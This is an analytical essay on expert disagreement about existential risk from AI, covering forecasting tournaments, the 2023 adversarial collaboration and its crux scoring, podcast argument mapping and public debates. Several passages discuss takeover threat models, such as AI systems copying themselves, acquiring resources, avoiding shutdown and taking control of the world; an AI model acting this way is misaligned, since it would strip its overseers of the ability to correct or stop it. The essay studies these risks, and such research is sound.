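Critics questioned whether the experts were typical of their fields. They were volunteers who had time for a four-month project, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant dealt with only a fraction of the others. Karger agreed that it was a convenience sample but pointed out that its estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. The most worried experts may also have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks negligible. These biases make the 3% and 0.38% estimates less representative of experts and superforecasters in general. They also matter for persuasion, because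 people who have built a career around a risk may be unusually reluctant to change their minds about it.

Drop-out is a more serious problem for measuring movement. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. If five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the two most worried ones leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger called drop-out a big problem for studying changes in belief, but thought that the people who left would probably not have moved much. Comparing only those who finished would remove the effect of departures on the median, but it could not show how the others' forecasts would have changed.

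Participants also had weak incentives to answer questions about the distant future accurately. Astral Codex Ten replies that most of the money rewarded other things, such as good arguments and short-term accuracy, and that nobody would bother to distort an answer of 0.4% or 3% for so little gain. This is a good reason to doubt that people distorted their forecasts, but it doesn't show that they worked hard on them. Reciprocal scoring rewarded people for knowing what the other side believed, which they could do without taking its arguments seriously.

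The numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public first put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 2%. After they saw the known probabilities of several rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Several people chose the lowest probability on the list, even when the researchers changed the list. Nobody ran this experiment on the experts or superforecasters. The two groups agreed about asteroids, which suggests that they can use very small numbers in the same way, but they could still disagree about AI partly because "3%" means different things to them.

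The objection most relevant to convergence is that the two sides hardly had a proper conversation. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. Experts and superforecasters met only after weeks of separate work, when many were tired, and they communicated through written comments. The organisers also did not require anonymity after the first stage. *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of the 2023 report with the 2025 article, quotes the researchers as conceding that this may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. Karger replied that critics can always ask for more engagement and that this study had more than earlier ones, but also wished the organisers had asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone.

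## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious danger. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. They also published a journal article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

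### Who took part and what they did

The institute chose the sceptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, all of whom the institute expected to put this chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the first candidates for this group.

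The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI taking control of the world would not count if it left a large and productive population alive.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant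 spent 31.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030.

### How far the two sides moved

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. How much the two groups converged depends on the scale used to measure the gap between them.

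| | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Concerned odds divided by sceptics' odds | 333 | 208 | 38% |
| Number of halvings needed to bring that ratio to 1 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |

The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth. The last row shows the same change on a logarithmic scale. At the start, it would have taken about 8.4 halvings to bring the concerned group's odds down to the sceptics' odds. After eight weeks, it would still have taken 7.7. Percentage points are more useful for comparing expected deaths, but the logarithmic scale is better for judging how much evidence still separates the two sides, because evidence multiplies odds.

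On either scale, the change in the medians depends on only two people. The concerned group's median fell because its middle member went from 25% to 20%. If this person had not changed their estimate, the median would have remained at 25%, whatever the others did. The sceptics' median rose because one person went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The average estimate fell by about a sixth in both groups, so by that measure the sceptics moved slightly away from the concerned group.

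Many participants did not attribute their changes to the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including the one with the group's median estimate, cited regulation or the growing attention to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were beginning to respond. The fourth had found evidence that early humans were less to blame for the extinction of related species than the participant had thought. The fifth credited the forum discussions, but now gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would take control without killing everyone, which is still a bad outcome. The sixth gave no reason.

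Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One who raised their estimate had noticed an inconsistency: they saw a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise their estimate on average should raise it now, so they multiplied theirs by ten. Another sceptic made several cuts without explaining them, then doubled their estimate because most people had given higher figures, and finished at a fifth of their starting estimate.

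Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed effects on participants' views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said they had updated their beliefs somewhat, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Whether the sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was poor engagement, which critics of the tournament had suspected. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories about dangerous AI lack real examples. The concerned group listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' side.

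The sceptics could also state the case for concern. They mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals, and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. They differed from the concerned group mainly in how often they cited the need for caution when the stakes are so high.

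The report describes this evidence against poor engagement as "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the researchers judged for themselves how well the lists matched, and people can repeat an argument without being able to reason with the model behind it. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. But the sceptics had extra reading, access to specialists and a median of 80 hours' work, and their median estimate still rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Lack of exposure to the arguments is therefore unlikely to explain their low estimates.

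### How the study scored cruxes

The next explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, the researchers needed to measure how much the answer to a question would change people's minds. Each participant gave a probability for the existential catastrophe (U), for a possible crux (C), and for U if C happened. The researchers could then calculate the probability of U if C did not happen.

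The *value of information* (VOI) is the amount one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The study's figures use base-10 logarithms. The researchers also divided each VOI by its maximum possible value, which is what the person would expect to gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

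The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is the amount by which the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities for U are a and b, the study measures their disagreement as D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). Then:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

When the two people disagree about the probability of C, the study uses the geometric mean of their odds. A crux with a positive VOD is *convergent*, and one with a negative VOD is *divergent*. D simplifies to (a − b) multiplied by the difference in their log odds, so it combines the two scales used above, the gap in percentage points and the gap in log odds. D between the groups' medians fell by about 27% during the project.

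The study's top crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report illustrates this crux with a sceptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
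| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

1. Yael's VOI is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. Certainty about the catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to her, so the crux provides about 1.35% of the maximum. For Blake the share is only about 0.01%.
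2. Blake's odds on METR finding the abilities are 0.18 and Yael's are 0.46. The geometric mean is 0.28, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%.
3. The expected disagreement after the answer is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466.
4. The VOD is 0.493 − 0.466, or about 0.026. This is 5.35% of their current disagreement.

The expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. The report gives 21.48, apparently from applying the 5.35% directly to the gap in points.

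If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried and the gap between them would grow. The crux is still convergent because they think METR probably won't find them, and Yael would then become less worried. They disagree about how strong the evidence would be, as well as in their priors. A positive finding would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by only 1.1.

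### What the cruxes explained

The METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting two slightly different wordings together. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair. Most of the dispute about 2100 therefore does not come from different expectations about the events by 2030 that the study examined. The answers to several much-discussed questions would not change the median person's forecast on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

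The most informative questions for the two groups were mostly different. This table gives the median share of the maximum VOI for some of the highest-ranked questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
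| The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people who reason as it does change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes as a sign of new evidence and were not simply planning to follow their peers. Gus, a sceptic, said that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, seemed to think very differently from him. If they did not convince him now, he said, he was not sure that a change in their views should change his.

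The strongest divergent crux is whether the alignment researchers become less worried. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both think the researchers will probably not change their minds, so learning the answer should widen the disagreement between Riley and Claire by about 10%.

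Participants on the same side could also read the same event in opposite ways. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower an estimate of 60% to 3% if METR found the dangerous abilities, reasoning that a system that openly demonstrated them would probably be well-intentioned. Five others in the group would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. The one question about a later date, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, divided people even more evenly. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate less, and four thought it made no difference. Among the concerned participants, Vincent thought an AI capable of such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella thought people would have to be controlling the AI successfully to get that much growth from it.

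These differences suggest that the labels "sceptic" and "concerned" each cover several models of the risk. The same question can narrow one pair's disagreement and widen another's, which helps explain why even the best crux had a modest effect on the median pair.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that no single question is likely to close a large gap, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. This is a sensible expectation, but it isn't necessarily true. Their own report includes an imaginary pair who put the risk at 1% and 40% but agree that it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so learning whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement.

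Probability theory limits how far the sceptics can expect to move. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to reaching 20%. The sceptics must expect any large narrowing of the gap to come mainly from the other side. Several answers together might shift estimates more than one would, but participants were not asked how they would respond to combinations.

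### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI or by people misusing it, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a world in which the typical country's average life satisfaction was below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

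| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each row is a separate median, so the rows do not add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents the result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

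The wider definition accounts for much of this agreement. By the end of the project, the concerned group's odds of an existential catastrophe before 2100 were 208 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes before 2100, they were about 6.5 times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to about 1.6. On the logarithmic scale, the wider definition accounted for about 70% of the narrowing. In percentage points, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduced it to 10.

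Like the two officials in the levee town, the two groups may also have had different outcomes in mind when they gave their 30% and 40%. The researchers asked for separate forecasts of each outcome only up to 2100. For that period, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that a powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, while the concerned group gave 2%.

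Different expectations about the long run still explain part of the disagreement. Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

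In later interviews and written comments, sceptics said they expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the gap. The two groups still disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

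The sceptics did not think their low estimates justified inaction. One of them, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the group broadly considered AI risk a serious, neglected problem and even a 0.1% to 1% risk frighteningly high. Another told the researchers that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. The two sides may therefore agree on some precautions while their estimates remain far apart, although the study did not ask them to choose between specific policies.

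### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about how to reason about the future in general. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics tend to list the steps that would lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people tend to do the same with the steps needed for survival. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

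The groups also preferred different kinds of evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, and pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

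The crux rankings partly support this explanation. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 2% if experts it chose agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would respond more to a demonstration of dangerous abilities.

But the study did not measure worldviews directly. Its evidence about them comes mostly from comments by participants, whom the researchers had recruited for their opposing opinions about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts should have changed their minds when they learned new ones, but concede that the discussions provided few. With so few new facts, people with different priors, or with different variables in their models of AI, could have kept disagreeing without having different worldviews. Asking both groups about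 an unrelated disputed risk would be a better test, and the researchers propose a similar project on another topic.

### How far the results generalise

With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of the cruxes is uncertain. The researchers repeatedly resampled their participants at random to see which rankings held. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers' opinions stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters' opinions ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of most other questions was largely noise.

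The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed. This made the debate clearer but left out people with intermediate estimates, who might have been easier to persuade. The sceptics had still given estimates below 1% after a tournament lasting several months, so the researchers were choosing partly from people whom the arguments had not persuaded. The study is therefore better evidence about committed opponents than about people new to the question.

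Open Philanthropy paid for the project and recommended concerned participants, so the concerned group may represent the views of one network better than those of AI experts in general. Open Philanthropy staff also suggested reading for the sceptics and provided one of the specialists who answered their questions. The extra reading and sessions gave the sceptics more exposure to the case for concern than the concerned group received to the case against. If this asymmetry had a strong effect, the sceptics should have moved further than the concerned group, but the concerned group moved further in percentage points.

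Some answers depended on how people interpreted a question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding deactivation" in the METR question meant running spare copies or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. When estimating the risk given a "yes", someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine an alarming event, while a sceptic may imagine one that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional estimates could then differ even if they would respond in the same way to the same event.

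Participants may also be poor at predicting how they will respond to evidence. After spending about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, yet three lowered their estimates within weeks, citing regulation or growing attention to the risk.

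## What researchers' public debates divide on, and whom they persuade

Eight weeks of structured debate barely changed the participants' views in the 2023 collaboration. Most people who follow the dispute over AI know it from interviews, open letters and public talks. These are less controlled than a study but far more common, and they may persuade their audiences even if they don't persuade the speakers.

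### A map of the premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find out which claims the two sides contradict each other on. They analysed the podcast of Lex Fridman, who interviews researchers and technology executives, usually for two to three hours. They covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026, in five steps:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
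2. From each summary, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also filled in premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, the pair counted as a disagreement.
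4. Within each disagreement they looked for *divergences*, where a claim on one side contradicts a claim on the other about the same thing.
5. They asked whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. A divergence that does not depend on any other is a *root divergence*.

At each step, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

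On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of these pairs as disagreements and found 12,761 root divergences in them. To see which types of premise were disputed disproportionately often, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root divergences with a base rate, the share it would have if every premise were equally likely to be disputed.

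| Type of premise | Base rate | Share of root divergences | Share divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 1.4 |
| forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 2.4 |
| present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 0.5 |
| values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 0.7 |

Definitions make up the small remainder. One conclusion can appear in a hundred pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and all four differences from the base rate remained.

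The podcast guests therefore disagreed mainly about what AI will do and why, and seldom about the present state of the technology or whether extinction would be bad. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 collaboration also found little sign of a moral conflict. Their own method can detect disputes about values where they exist. A third of the guests' divergences over AI companions concerned values, although that sample was too small to show that this exceeded the base rate.

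The low figure for facts shows that speakers seldom contradict each other's facts, but not that they rely on the same ones. A divergence requires two contradictory claims about the same thing, so a fact that one speaker relies on and the other has never considered does not count. The engineer who thinks only about the dam's wall and the hydrologist who thinks only about floods would produce no factual divergences.

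Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI often seem to be answering different questions. Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments about this risk by the mechanism they describe and found 70 mechanisms. Twelve speakers used the main pessimistic one, that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Ten used a leading optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off may never have formed a view about what goals it would pursue.

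### One pair in detail

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of expert opinion. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, LeCun thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. In separate episodes of the podcast, LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them, while Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

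The models found seven divergences between them, of which three were roots:

- **Forecast:** will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
- **Cause:** if some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them and make the failure recoverable?
- **Fact:** people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that record apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

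The models traced the other four divergences to the forecast. In one, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to perpetual motion. In another, LeCun expects developers to add guardrails step by step as AI improves, while Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

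This is a helpful summary of two long interviews, but some of the models' judgements are doubtful. Settling how gradually AI will improve would not settle whether software can be free of bugs. Yampolskiy also argues that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, can never provide complete certainty, and that argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. The causal and factual roots both depend on his claim that there is no second chance, so they may be one question. The two conclusions may not even conflict, since a person could think a risk manageable and also accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, as most people do with turbojets.

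A root divergence, which other divergences depend on, is also different from a crux, which a person's conclusion depends on. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, so he could give up one and still hold the conclusion. Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on a single chain of reasoning, which may be easier to refute. Someone who used the map to plan a conversation could spend an hour settling a root divergence and find that neither person's estimate had changed.

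Most of the speakers that Koçak and colleagues compared had never debated each other. The researchers accept that in a real conversation, clarifications and concessions would remove some divergences and create others. They also note that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the models' own summaries of the interviews and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later decisions about which divergences were roots.

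The map is also limited because its five types do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims of existential risk from AI are untestable, and therefore closer to religion than to science. Participants in the 2023 collaboration thought differences of this kind were the deepest.

A direct survey of experts found a similar main split. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of catastrophe, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. Koçak and colleagues similarly describe a debate over whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee.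 The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring. But the labels explain less than they seem to, because someone who calls AI uncontrollable has already accepted much of the case for a high probability.

### Exchanges between named opponents

Opponents who write to each other can correct misunderstandings and concede points, unlike guests in separate interviews. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, have debated AI in writing since at least 2022.

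That year they took part in an email discussion about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released two years earlier. Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker and three other participants, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were on the whole more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. They disagreed about what the same system's performance was evidence of. Alexander later described one of the blunders, in which GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. He expected later models to avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly.

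Pinker was still dismissive in 2023. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said discussions of existential risk were cut off from biology, psychology and the history of technology, and piled one dubious assumption on another. Koçak and colleagues' podcast data give little support for applying this last criticism to only one side. Across all the AI topics they studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

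In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and that the result depends on who attends. He thought bets were useful only on predictions that people can check. He also set out four arguments against the doomsday scenarios. Alexander answered on his blog, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

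Pinker and Alexander both made concessions. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He also said he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, that progress in AI will level off eventually, and that today's systems are still worse than people at some things.

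Neither Pinker nor Alexander changed his conclusion. Pinker still called most of the doomsday scenarios preposterous. Alexander did not concede the main point in his reply, and Pinker summarised his published estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity as ranging from one in five to one in three. Four days after his second letter, Pinker made the sceptical case again on a podcast, which Shermer (2026) introduced in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

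The concessions had so little effect because each man's conclusion also rests on other premises. Pinker was wrong about how fast AI would improve, but he also argues that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which faster progress does not refute. LeCun made much the same argument on Fridman's podcast, saying that social species have an inbuilt drive to dominate and that people have little reason to give one to a machine. Alexander can accept that progress will level off and still keep his conclusion, because he sees no reason for it to do so before AI overtakes people.

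The two also answered different kinds of questions. Pinker first argued that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended indefinitely, when any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that he does not need a theory of intelligence, because GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 by any ordinary standard and he expects later models to be better still. He compared "intelligent" to "big". People may argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cited research in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a wide range of tests.

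This is a good answer to the claim that it makes no sense to call one AI more intelligent than another, because it turns a dispute about a definition into a forecast that can be tested on later models. But Pinker also argued that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Better test scores don't settle that claim, which is about causes, since an AI might reason brilliantly and still have to wait months for the results of an experiment.

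Pinker's second letter contains a smaller misunderstanding. It opens by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills everyone. Pinker then says that Alexander has given no dates of his own, but that *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year. The quoted passage puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the most likely year for some earlier step. A reader could wrongly conclude that *AI 2027* predicted extinction within weeks.

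Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do than about the danger. According to the Chinese report, Pinker favours careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, while Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. They could probably support many of the same safety measures, though Alexander would go further.

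Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, and Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, began their exchange in agreement about policy. Shapira reports in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that both support a pause in AI development. But Casper is relatively unworried about human extinction and fears that a handful of companies will use very powerful AI to weaken everyone else. He wants to stop research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals because success would give those companies more power. Shapira fears that nobody will be able to control such systems, and he complains that alignment teams are doing too little.

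Shapira and Casper can campaign together for a pause without settling which danger is greater, because a pause makes sense under both of their models. They agree only on policies like this, which excludes alignment research, since it would reduce the danger Shapira fears and increase the one Casper fears.

*varieties of doom*, an essay on AI risk, suggests another reason why such conversations seldom change people's minds. It argues that "doom" covers seven different outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and that a person who stops believing in one worries about the next. This would make worried people hard to reassure, because an opponent would have to address every outcome. The same reasoning applies to optimists such as LeCun, who has several separate reasons for thinking that AI is safe, each of which an opponent would have to address. Having many arguments is not a fault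 in either case, because if a person's reasons really are independent, losing one should change the conclusion only a little.

### People who listen

Someone without a settled view may be easier to persuade than either opponent in a debate. The commentator Richard Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that an email discussion with Pinker and an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, both sceptics of AI risk, shifted his views "quite a bit". He also says that he had not set out to disprove the case for concern but happened to know two of the smartest people who reject it, so his opinion depended partly on whom he knew.

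People who hear both sides may alternate between them instead of settling on a view in between. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* compares reading the two accounts of AI's future to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. In one account, AI is a normal technology like electricity, to which society will adapt, and in the other it leads to disaster. Each seems obviously right until the reader switches to the other. A reader who alternates like this might say "50%" without ever believing that the truth lies in the middle.

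A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 gives a measure of how an audience responds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

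Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the results of anonymous surveys that attendees took before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

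Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The change depended strongly on how much they said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
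| a great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about it before, and also moved up.

Newcomers' and experts' estimates diverged after they heard the same hour of discussion. Beforehand, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear connection with their estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more.

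Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them. If experts had already heard those arguments, they had less reason to revise their estimates, and both groups would have behaved sensibly. But newcomers may also be worse at spotting weak arguments, or experts may be too committed to their opinions to respond to strong ones. All three explanations fit the same pattern, so we can't use the survey to distinguish between them.

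The evidence about experts is especially thin, because there were only ten and they rated their own expertise. If each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would have been about an 8% chance that none of them would have done so. The average fall of four points comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they describe the finding as tentative.

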